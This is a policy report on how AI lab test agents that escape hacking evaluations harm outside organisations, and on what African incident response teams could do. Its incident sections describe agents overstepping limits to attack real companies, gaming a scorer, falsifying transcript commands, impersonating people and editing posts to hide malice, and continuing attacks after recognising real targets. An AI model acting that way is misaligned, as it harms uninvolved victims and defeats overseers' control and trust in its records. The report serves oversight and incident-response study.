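# Who responds when an AI lab's agent harms computer systems in another country

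## The question, the parties and an example

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The companies that develop these models (labs) regularly test how well their agents can break into computers. In 2026, agents in several of these tests reached the open internet and got into the systems of organisations uninvolved in the tests. Some of those organisations didn't notice until the lab told them.

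What happens next depends a good deal on where the victim is. Dominioni and Hinkel report that 59 per cent of African countries have a national team for computer security incidents, compared with 96 per cent of European countries, in *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation*, a policy brief from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. The question is who would respond if the next victim were in an African state with little capacity to handle such incidents.

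Australia has already had to consider this question. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that an agent of the American lab OpenAI had hacked the country's Medicare Statistics Portal in June 2026 and opened both public and non-public files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company's response. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's subsequent *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* covers reporting obligations, criminal offences, regulation and the flow of information between agencies. A state with far fewer specialists would have to consider much the same issues.

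### Test agents, safeguards and sandboxes

A test agent is an AI model that works autonomously with tools while evaluators assess its abilities. A common test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag exercise, which the American lab Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The evaluators hide secret information, the flag, on another machine on the network. They give the model a fictional scenario and let it use any method to break in and retrieve the flag. Some of these exercises take place in a simulated network called a cyber range.

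Models on public sale run behind classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous work such as an attack on somebody's server. Labs switch these filters off for hacking tests because they want to know what the model itself can do, so that they can decide how strong the safeguards on a released version must be. A test with the filters on would mostly measure the filters. OpenAI (2026) gave this reason in its first statement on the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the labs' models, explains in its *Incident Report* that it also left internet access on, because a capable human attacker would have it.

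With the filters off, Anthropic's models still had their safety training, which gives the model itself a tendency to refuse or hold back. That training did not reliably stop them. Anthropic accepts that testing without the filters is safe only if the lab contains the test properly, so safety then depends mostly on the sandbox.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which the agent's commands run. In AISI's arrangement, the model itself stays outside the sandbox, and separate software runs its commands inside. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* distinguishes limits on the tools an agent may use, a barrier that keeps it from taking over the host machine, and control over what it can reach across the network. The network barrier matters most to a company elsewhere on the internet. It often has an opening because agents need to install software. In the Hugging Face case, the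 opening was an internal store of software packages, and OpenAI's later technical report describes how the agents found an unknown flaw in that store and got through.

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects that people have lumped different failures together. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI connected its agents on purpose. In his view, the tests had a lack of monitoring in common.

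### Which cases count

The victim sees only that an AI agent has been in its servers, so quite different situations can look alike. A criminal may have used an AI model to break in. That person meant harm, and the police look for them much as they would for any other hacker. Or a business may have given a task to an agent it bought, and the agent damaged somebody else's systems while doing it. In that case the business chose the task, and the lab's filters were presumably on. Martin thinks responsibility for agents in general use is the larger question, and he may well be right, but it is a separate one. This report covers only test agents that leave their tests.

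When a test agent causes the harm, there is no criminal or customer between the lab and the victim. The lab or its evaluator wrote the task, switched off the filters and keeps the transcripts, which record step by step what the model wrote, the commands it gave and the results. So the victim has, at least in principle, a known company to turn to, and that company holds nearly all the evidence.

Some agents are harder to classify as test agents. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, traced agents that tried to hack three public data providers in May and June 2026, including an Australian government health institute. They link two of the three attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. These agents were looking up ordinary data, not taking a hacking test, and turned to hacking when the normal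 ways of getting the data failed. For the purposes of a response they belong with test agents because, on the evidence so far, the lab was running them itself. Test agents also include those taking tests that aren't about hacking. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* records three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff during an outside company's evaluation of alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

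People disagree about how much of this is the models' doing. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, and she worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents. Anthropic at first took a similar view and called its incidents closer to operational failures. It partly retracted this in a later assessment, which said its models had been reckless and had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. For a victim abroad, the dispute matters less than it might seem, at least until a court has to decide about fault, because either way the lab and the evaluator are the ones who can stop the agent and hand over the records.

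### An imagined case

A payment company in a West African state runs its web application on servers in the capital. It keeps its customer database in Europe, in a large cloud company's "region" (a group of data centres).

On 1 April an agent built on a Californian lab's model is working through a capture-the-flag exercise that an outside evaluator runs for the lab. The prompt names a target company that the evaluator made up and states that there is no internet access. The made-up name happens to match a real payment company's web address, and the internet connection is open by mistake. The agent cannot reach its simulated target, finds the real company and gets in through a weak password. It copies more passwords from the web application and uses them to take several hundred customer records from the database. The exercise then ends, and nobody at the payment company notices the intrusion.

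On 24 July, 114 days later, the lab searches its old transcripts and finds the intrusion. On 27 July it sends notice.

Most of this example comes from an incident that Anthropic reported, but the West African location and the split between local servers and a European database are imagined. During an exercise, Anthropic's model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic found this incident and two others on 24 July 2026, in a review of 141,006 test runs, and wrote to the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had detected nothing, and at the end of July it was still trying to reach the third. Its July report does not name the organisations or their countries.

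The long delay of 114 days is realistic too. Anthropic's evaluator was the security company Irregular, whose *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why such runs are hard to spot. They made up fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, and the trouble usually began hundreds of steps in. The logs of a hacking test are also full of attacks by design, so ordinary monitoring software flags nearly everything. Anthropic took even longer to find one incident from January 2026, which its first search missed and which it found only in August.

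### The parties

- The lab develops the model. In the imagined case it is a company in California, and it holds the transcripts.
- The evaluator builds and runs the test, and may or may not be the lab itself. Irregular's work for labs typically means thousands of simulations before a release, with results due in two or three days.
- A cloud or platform company often stands between agent and victim. Here it is the cloud company with the database. After its own incident AISI turned to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and GitHub helped to remove what the agents had left behind and to tell the users they had dealt with.
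- The victim is the payment company. Behind it are the several hundred customers whose records the agent took, and they have no dealings with the lab at all.
- The national CSIRT is the team that a country designates to handle computer security incidents and to deal with its counterparts abroad.
- The police investigate the intrusion as a possible crime. For evidence in another country they normally depend on mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state asks another to collect or hand over evidence.
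- The home state is the one in which the lab or the evaluator has its base, in this case the United States.
- The victim state is the one in which the harmed organisation has its base.

The database adds a complication because some of the evidence is in a European country that is neither the home state nor the victim state.

The national CSIRT (computer security incident response team) is probably the least familiar of these parties. Many countries call theirs a CIRT or a CERT, the latter a trademark of Carnegie Mellon University. Dominioni and Hinkel point out that states have never agreed on a definition, but the team is generally understood to coordinate the national response to serious incidents, give early warnings and act as the official point of contact for foreign teams. A Californian lab that gets no answer from the payment company could therefore write to the CSIRT in the capital.

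How much the CSIRT could do with the letter depends on its mandate. Some national teams serve everyone in the country, including private firms, while others serve only some of these groups. A state may also have a CSIRT for the financial sector, which would know the payment company better. Where no national team exists, the team that protects government networks sometimes fills in. The last resort is a regional body, the African Forum of Computer Emergency Response Teams.

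In a variant of the case, the evaluator is a government institute like AISI instead of a private company. Everything else stays the same, including the dates, the data, the victim and the traces in the payment company's logs. AISI opened its internet connection deliberately, but the imagined institute leaves its connection open by mistake, as the private evaluator did. A government institute is part of a state, and under international law its acts can count as acts of that state, while a private company's normally do not. The institute may also be in a different country from the lab. AISI is British and tests American models, so a victim of one of those tests would have to deal with both Britain and the United States.

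### From detection to remedy

Detection means that someone at the victim or the lab discovers that an intrusion took place. Notice means telling the victim, or an authority in the victim state, that the intrusion took place and what the agent accessed or changed. Technical attribution uses evidence to establish which machines, model and organisation an intrusion came from. Legal attribution applies the rule that decides whether conduct counts as a state's under international law. Remedy means redress for the victim, through repair of systems, compensation, punishment or reparation between states.

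Each of these depends on the one before. If the Californian lab never searches its old transcripts, the payment company has nothing to report, and the stolen passwords keep working. If the lab finds the intrusion but sends its message to a mailbox that nobody reads, nobody in the capital saves the server logs or asks the cloud company for the database records. Without those, neither the payment company nor the police can trace the intrusion or check the lab's account of it. If nobody can say where the agent came from, the payment company has no one to claim compensation from, and the victim state has no other state to complain to.

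In the imagined case, the payment company learns from a single message on 27 July that an intrusion happened, what the agent took and whose agent it was. This is convenient, but the company has to trust that the lab searched thoroughly and disclosed everything it found.

A victim with a good security team depends less on others. Hugging Face detected the intruder and had begun to contain it before anyone there knew that the agents were OpenAI's. It made the incident public on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI told it whose agents they were. It could start repairing its systems without that information, but would have needed it to claim compensation.

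## What test agents did to outside systems in 2026

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find a software flaw and write a working attack on it. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In its August technical report, OpenAI counted 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

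OpenAI had not intended the agents to communicate with each other. Each ran in its own sandbox, but they all fetched software packages from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave notes for others there. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board between 8 and 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently of the labs, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

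OpenAI had warnings before July. On 26 May agents got onto the internet through the store, and around that time an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the store offline. OpenAI rebuilt it and closed the routes it knew about. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

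OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but people did receive an alert in June and let the test continue.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working logins of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next morning agents began uploading malicious data files that made Hugging Face's servers disclose internal credentials. By the afternoon they were running their own commands on the servers. They eventually ran code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for the site. They also took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier 2026) quotes the company's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600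 actions between 9 and 13 July. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this.

OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' messages and reasoning, conclude that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents stole data from Hugging Face, which then spent a long time rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

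Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort real alarms from false ones, flagged it. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. Its staff then tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the safety filters on those models blocked the requests. They instead ran a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent built on an unknown model. By then, the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

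On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had touched OpenAI's data. (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates this to 16 July.) OpenAI's own investigation started with an alert on 19 July about a different problem, agents taking over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which is how the companies worked out that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

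OpenAI took 12 days after the agents regained internet access to learn what they had done with it, and was partly lucky to find out that soon. It might well have taken longer if the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone on 19 July.

Did the FBI contact OpenAI early? The published reporting doesn't support that. Hugging Face had gone to the FBI before OpenAI got in touch on 20 July, according to Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), citing Reuters, likewise has OpenAI noticing only after the FBI had heard of the attack. That order of events doesn't mean that the FBI tipped OpenAI off. OpenAI's own report traces the discovery to its monitoring tool and its exchange with Hugging Face. The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI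 underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

### The other accounts and the transcripts

During the same attack, the agents used credentials left exposed online to enter four accounts on four services. OpenAI said in an update on 28 July that the agents used one account as a relay and one for storage, and only read the contents of the other two. Agents in other tests had entered a few more accounts.

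Nolan identified one of the companies involved as Modal Labs, a cloud company in New York. A Modal customer had left open a program that let anyone on the internet run code, and the agents used it as a base. Modal said its own platform was unharmed. OpenAI calls the company that hosted the storage account "Organization 1" and has not named it.

OpenAI said it would continue notifying the owners of the services. But an exposed password usually belongs to a customer of the service, so an account holder in Lagos or Dakar, for example, would presumably have to rely on the service to pass the message on.

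Wijk and colleagues also checked whether the agents had falsified their own transcripts. Many wanted to, because they expected the scorer to read the transcripts for signs of cheating. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that reviewers evaluated, agents had made one command look like another, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs. The answer matters to outsiders because the transcripts are most of the evidence. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that fifteen American state attorneys general have already told OpenAI to preserve its records.

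The independent reviewers took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July and didn't examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's handling of the affair. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, but they say they noted any important removals.

### Anthropic and Irregular

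Anthropic started searching its old transcripts on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. It found its three incidents in six of the 141,006 runs. All six were capture-the-flag exercises in an environment run by Irregular. Anthropic blames the open internet connection on a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular.

Four of the six runs were part of the incident on which the imagined payment company is based, and all four used Claude Opus 4.7. In each, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company it was attacking was real, but it never stopped the attack for that reason.

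A newer model, Claude Mythos 5, caused the second incident. It found a fictional company's setup instructions, which told new employees to install a software package that did not exist. The model wrote a malicious package under that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. PyPI required an email address, and the first email providers the model tried required a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number, failed, and then found a provider that didn't require one. Early in the run it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet it saw was a simulation, partly because the date on the machines was 2026.

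The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The model collected credentials from that company's scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package, and Anthropic later notified PyPI and the security company. Anthropic's post does not mention notifying the owners of the other 14 systems. Some of those may also have been scanners. Anyone in the world can install a package from PyPI, so the victims of such an attack could be in any country.

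In the third incident, an unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 other targets on the internet. It broke into one company's web application using well-known techniques. Later it concluded from the evidence that the target was real and stopped.

The models needed no unusual skill to get in through weak passwords and pages that required no login. The earliest of the incidents dated from April, so the victims that had noticed nothing could have been unaware for about three or four months. Irregular was notified on the same day as these victims. Anthropic announced that METR would review these incidents as well.

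### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst incident, an agent proposed malicious code for a public open-source project on GitHub and posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent files to real people and planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools to find. One member of the public grew suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several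 cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was careful.

One agent left public notes on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the notes and used the accounts. At OpenAI, on 19 July, agents had similarly recovered keys that the earlier agents, built on a different model, had left in the package store, and used them to regain control of the store. An intrusion may therefore outlast the run that caused it, so whoever cleans up has to find everything the agent left behind.

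The first of these actions took place on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, the team had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. The alert came from the institute's general monitoring because the test had no live monitoring of its own. AISI informed GitHub and other affected parties before it published its account.

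AISI and Anthropic both published further analyses of the incident in October. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI researchers replayed the scenario and found that Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when they asked the model separately about such an attack, it often called the attack harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave if they did not think so. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

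### Meta, and what volunteers found

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Volunteers made many of the later discoveries by searching the public internet for traces of agents.

One group, the Nightingale Collective, came across DseWiki, a nearly dormant German-language wiki for programmers. OpenAI's agents had used it to trade answers to a timed test and share ways around their restrictions. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits. According to tbreak's account of the researchers' findings, the agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and succeeded on 24 May, and the activity stopped on 22 June. It went unreported until 4 September. This was not really a break-in, since anyone may edit DseWiki,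 and probably few people were using the site.

OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks by then, according to people cited by NDTV. A spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki did not belong in that report because it had nothing to do with Hugging Face, and that the company had acted in good faith and disclosed the relevant incidents. That is a reasonable defence of the report, but it does not explain why nobody published anything about the wiki separately.

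More cases followed within days. Fortune (2026) reported on 12 further websites where agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had posted messages and shared data. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers finding one site after another. Agents had also misused RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby language. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI's staff realised their own AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective had found the activity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, 2026).

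In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Bielefeld, found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two user accounts on Hugging Face and sent the site oddly formatted files as early as 13 May, apparently to look for a way in. There is no evidence that they found one. OpenAI replied that its August report had covered that day's events. The report does describe an agent that used an exposed login to look for a file, but researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the probing went further than that. OpenAI then notified Hugging Face privately, about four months after the event.

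Wiedermann-Moeller believes that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught the probing in May. That may be too generous to OpenAI, because its staff saw agents misbehaving in May and June and the tests continued.

In May and June, test agents hacked Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal and made attempts on three public data providers. The probing of Epoch AI's website in October came after the labs had promised tighter controls.

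### Where the victims were

Hugging Face is based in New York (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and so is Modal. Other known victims were in Australia, and DseWiki serves German speakers. Anthropic has not named its three victims or said where they are, and OpenAI has not identified most of the account holders. AISI's account does not give the location of the people its agents tried to deceive. None of the victims named in these accounts is an African organisation.

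That is weak evidence that no African organisation was affected. Most of the publicly named victims either had security staff who caught the intruder and managers who chose to speak about it, or ran public websites where volunteers could find the traces. A firm with private servers and no security team would remain unknown unless the lab named it. Two of Anthropic's three victims resemble such a firm at least in having noticed nothing, and one of the three could be much like the imagined payment firm.

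### Poor containment or bad behaviour?

Considerable evidence supports Anthropic's first view that its incidents were mainly operational failures. The prompts wrongly ruled out internet access, and a capture-the-flag exercise instructs the model to attack. OpenAI's experiments also suggest that the set-up matters a great deal. When its researchers ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

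OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Its review of the training records found that models had received rewards for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended. In one exercise, a model had to change the time on a social media post, but the interface offered no way to do so. The model gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and got the reward. Models probed for such workarounds more often as training went on. Wijk and colleagues add that the agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, partly from a general inclination to help other agents.

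Each excuse offered for the models covers only some of the cases. Impossible tasks may explain much of what happened at OpenAI, but some agents at AISI targeted outsiders even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. A mistaken belief that everything was simulated may explain how Anthropic's incidents began, but not the four runs that continued after the model had recognised a real company, or the AISI replays in which agents were told explicitly in the prompt that the target was real.

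Better containment would have prevented nearly all of the harm, whatever the models were inclined to do, and it is what a lab can fix soonest. But containment failed in different ways at different organisations within a few months, so the models' behaviour also matters to outsiders. In Anthropic's third incident, for example, the model itself ended the attack.

### From intrusion to notice

Hugging Face waited nine days to learn whose agents had attacked it. Victims that depended on somebody else to notice the attack generally waited much longer, and some were notified partly by luck. Anthropic searched its transcripts because OpenAI had gone public, and OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents with help from Hugging Face, which had investigated thoroughly. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a less watchful company in July, Anthropic's victims from April might have waited even longer.

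The delays below start at the first known intrusion and end with the first message that told the victim about the intrusion or identified its source. For DseWiki, they end with the researchers' publication.

| Incident | First known intrusion | Who noticed first | Notice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, incident missed by the first search | January | Anthropic, in August | August or later | At least 6 months |
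| Anthropic, earliest of the three incidents | April | Anthropic, on 24 July | Sent 27 July | 88 to 117 days, or longer if this was the organisation it could not reach |
| OpenAI, probing of Hugging Face | 13 May | Outside researcher, in September | September | About 4 months |
| OpenAI, DseWiki | 24 May | OpenAI, reportedly, some weeks before publication | 4 September | 103 days |
| OpenAI, Modal's customer | 9 July | Unclear | Modal knew by 29 July | At most 20 days for Modal |
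| OpenAI, main attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 9 days |
| AISI, GitHub and its users | 25 July | AISI, on 28 July | 28 July or later | At least 3 days |

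## What African incident response teams can do

Hugging Face had its own security staff, who found the intruder and rebuilt the machines. A small payment company in West Africa would more likely have to ask for help, and the national CSIRT is the obvious place to ask. Some African teams could probably start work the same day, but some states have no team.

### Five things a team may lack

People often say that African teams have "limited capacity". Capacity here can mean at least five different things, and a team may have some of them and lack the rest.

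- Legal authority is the power to make others cooperate, for instance by ordering a company to keep its logs or to report an intrusion.
- A reachable contact is an address or telephone number that a stranger abroad can find and that somebody answers.
- Data on its own networks tells the team which machines in the country are exposed or already compromised, and who runs them.
- Forensic skill and tools let the team copy evidence without damaging it and work out what an intruder did.
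- Staff means enough people to deal with an incident at night, or with two incidents at once, and to carry on when somebody leaves.

*The Commonwealth Computer Emergency Response Teams Toolkit for Africa* (Commonwealth Secretariat, 2025), a handbook by cybersecurity specialists from Commonwealth countries, attributes the shortages to poor infrastructure, too little money, scarce skills and patchy laws. It includes a model law that shows how far a team's authority might go. Under this law, operators of critical infrastructure must report an incident within 24 hours of detecting it or risk a fine or prison. The team can investigate reported incidents and order steps to contain them. It may look inside a company's systems only with the company's consent or a court order.

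In the imagined case, the team's domestic powers are probably enough, because a payment company that wants help will agree. But a law like this gives the team no power over a cloud company in Europe or a lab in California, so the team can only ask them to cooperate.

The handbook lists national teams in 23 African countries, but a lab that relied on the list could easily contact the wrong team or find none. One of the two entries for South Africa is the in-house team of First National Bank. The entry for Kenya is CSIRT-Kenya, although National KE-CIRT/CC (2026) publishes the country's quarterly threat reports. Togo, which has one of the better-connected teams in West Africa, is missing.

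This is an old problem. ITWeb Africa tried the websites of several national teams for an undated article, *Africa lacks computer emergency response team readiness*. Only Mauritius's site worked normally. South Africa's was offline, Kenya's was temporarily unavailable, and Tunisia's displayed a notice that it had blocked an attempted attack.

Even a correct address may belong to somebody who has left. Dominioni and Hinkel say high staff turnover damages trust between national teams, because the people who knew each other move on. They also mention language barriers and suggest that each team have a multilingual contact for requests from abroad. Teams in much of West Africa would need one to handle a message in English from California.

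### Measuring a team with SIM3

Response teams have a standard way to assess themselves, the Open CSIRT Foundation's Security Incident Management Maturity Model (SIM3). Shadowserver's *ECOWAS Region* (2026) describes it briefly. Shadowserver is a non-profit foundation that scans the internet for vulnerable machines and sends national teams free daily reports on what it finds. ECOWAS, the Economic Community of West African States, now has 12 members.

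SIM3 has 44 parameters in four areas: organisation, human resources, tools and processes. The assessor rates each one from level 0 to level 4. For example, one parameter covers how people can reach the team in an emergency. At level 0 the team has no arrangement. At level 1 the staff know what to do, but nobody has written it down. At level 2 they have written it down, at level 3 the head of the team has formally approved it, and at level 4 somebody above the team audits it regularly.

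So a high score means that the team has settled and documented its arrangements, but it may still be unable to help. A mandate that covers only government networks could reach level 4, and the team would still have to turn the payment company away. A team of three experienced people who write little down might score badly and do the job well. Teams also score themselves in the foundation's online version. Even so, it would show a government where its team is weak, and Shadowserver recommends that ECOWAS states make it compulsory for their teams.

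### How the teams developed

Much of the early push for African teams came from network engineers. At their 2004 meeting in Dakar, a speaker from FIRST, the global Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, gave a talk titled "We all need CSIRTs in Africa". Tunisia and Mauritius had national teams by the end of that decade, but AfricaCERT (2011) still wrote in its founding document that few African countries had anyone to deal with incidents.

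AfricaCERT, the African Forum of Computer Emergency Response Teams, grew out of the same engineers' meetings. A workshop in Kigali in May 2010 called for a response team for the whole region, and delegates in Dar es Salaam developed the plan in June 2011. They wanted to share experience, build a network of trusted contacts, and develop people with the skills to start teams in their own countries. They said they did not aim to tell governments what to do, and AfricaCERT has kept to that. Its services include training, access to tools and a trusted forum where responders can meet, according to *AfricaCERT*, a profile by the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise.

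JPCERT/CC's *Supporting CSIRT Activities for Africa (in Tunisia)* (2019) describes how the Japanese response team has trained African teams since 2010, with AfricaCERT arranging the venues and finding the participants. In November 2024, AfricaCERT and FIRST held a symposium in Livingstone, Zambia, where Shadowserver spent a full day teaching people to use its free reports. AfricaCERT (2026) also invited teams to an online course during the 2026 Africa Internet Summit.

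FIRST has more than 800 member teams around the world. It cannot make anyone act, but a member can usually reach a colleague in another country. Among ECOWAS members, only Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Nigeria and Togo have national teams in FIRST.

The other large supporter is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. ITU's *National CIRT* records assessments of whether 33 countries in its Africa region were ready to set up a national team. It lists only eight African countries where ITU then established one: Botswana, Burkina Faso, The Gambia, Ghana, Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and Zambia. Work in Burundi and Malawi was still in progress.

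Britain, Germany and the European Union have paid for much of the rest. Britain's foreign ministry funded the Commonwealth handbook and several of Shadowserver's projects in Africa. This could become awkward in the variant of the imagined case where a government institute runs the test. If the institute were British, the team might have to investigate a state that had helped pay for its training. The team could still do its job, but its government might be slower to complain.

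Several African countries have made visible progress. In April 2019, Shadowserver's *In the Service of National CERT's (revisited)* listed Benin, Botswana, Cameroon and Ethiopia among the countries where the foundation had no national team to contact. All four now have one, and Benin's receives Shadowserver's daily reports and belongs to FIRST. The list doesn't prove that these countries had no team in 2019, since it also included Argentina and Albania, which already had teams. The ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index for 2024 found that the Africa region had advanced since 2021. It also reported shortages of skills, staff, equipment and money in every region of the world, not only Africa.

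Teams also practise together. In May 2025, an international exercise in Dubai drew participants from 138 countries, and Egypt's team came first, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt earns top honours at ITU Global CyberDrill 2025*. Two months later, ITU and INTERPOL, the international police organisation, ran a drill for African teams in Brazzaville. ITU cancelled its global drill in 2026 but held one for Africa and the Arab states at Victoria Falls, Zimbabwe, from 30 June to 3 July. The Council of Europe's *CyberSouth+ supports partner countries to participate in the 2026 ITU Inter-Regional CyberDrill* (2026) describes its two tracks, one on technical intelligence about threats and the other on crisis management and cooperation with the police.

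A good result in a drill shows that a team can work on a prepared problem under pressure, but it is weaker evidence that the team would notice and answer an unexpected email from an AI lab.

### Plans to link the teams

AfricaCERT is an association of responders. The secretariat of Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, set up a newer body for governments, the African Network of Cybersecurity Authorities (ANCA). TechAfrica News' *Ghana Re-Elected as Chair of African Network of Cybersecurity Authorities* (2025) reports that the members chose Ghana's Cyber Security Authority as chair for a second term at their sixth meeting, in Rabat in September 2025. The article also reports that Morocco has promised a regional response team that would assist ANCA's members directly. That would be a real change for small states, because the team's job would be to respond to incidents and not only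 to train people.

ANCA also plans to link the national teams so they can exchange warnings in real time and respond jointly to cross-border incidents. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that, after meeting with its partners in April 2026, ANCA committed to starting two or three pilot projects by the third quarter of the year, including one on linking the teams. That date has passed, and it isn't clear whether the pilots began. AlgeriaTech expects the work to take about a decade, so for now it would be unwise to count on the network in an emergency.

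In July 2026 the Alliance for Financial Inclusion (2026) published design options for a regional mechanism through which financial regulators could share information about cyber threats to digital finance. Such a mechanism would benefit payment companies.

Several states have created or announced new agencies. INTERPOL's yearly assessment of cybercrime in Africa (2026) mentions a National Cybersecurity Centre in Angola, established in 2025, that has regulatory powers. Mauritius plans a National Cyber-Resilience and Cybersecurity Agency, and South Sudan's parliament has passed a bill that sets up a cybercrime department in the justice ministry. A regulator can give a response team some of the legal authority it lacks, but it won't improve the team's forensic skill unless the state also hires people.

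### How many states have a team

ITU now counts 143 national teams worldwide but doesn't break that figure down by continent. An older ITU table, *CIRT Status*, showed 132 teams, 19 of them in an Africa region of 44 states. That region excludes Egypt, Morocco, Somalia and several other African countries, which ITU groups with the Arab states.

The annex to Dominioni and Hinkel's brief is more useful because it names every state that had a national CSIRT in August 2025. Of these, 32 are African, which is the 59 per cent mentioned at the start. The other 22 African states had none. The list draws on databases from ITU, FIRST and regional networks, and it includes government teams that also serve as the national CSIRT.

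Dominioni and Hinkel's list omits five of the 12 West African states in ECOWAS: Cabo Verde, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia and Senegal. Six months later, in February 2026, Shadowserver wrote that two members, which it did not name, had no defined national CSIRT, leaving ten that did. Three states may have set up a team in between, but since there is no agreed definition, it seems likelier that the two sources define a national CSIRT differently. The seven members on Dominioni and Hinkel's list are the same seven whose teams take Shadowserver's daily reports, so for practical purposes seven is probably a better guide than ten.

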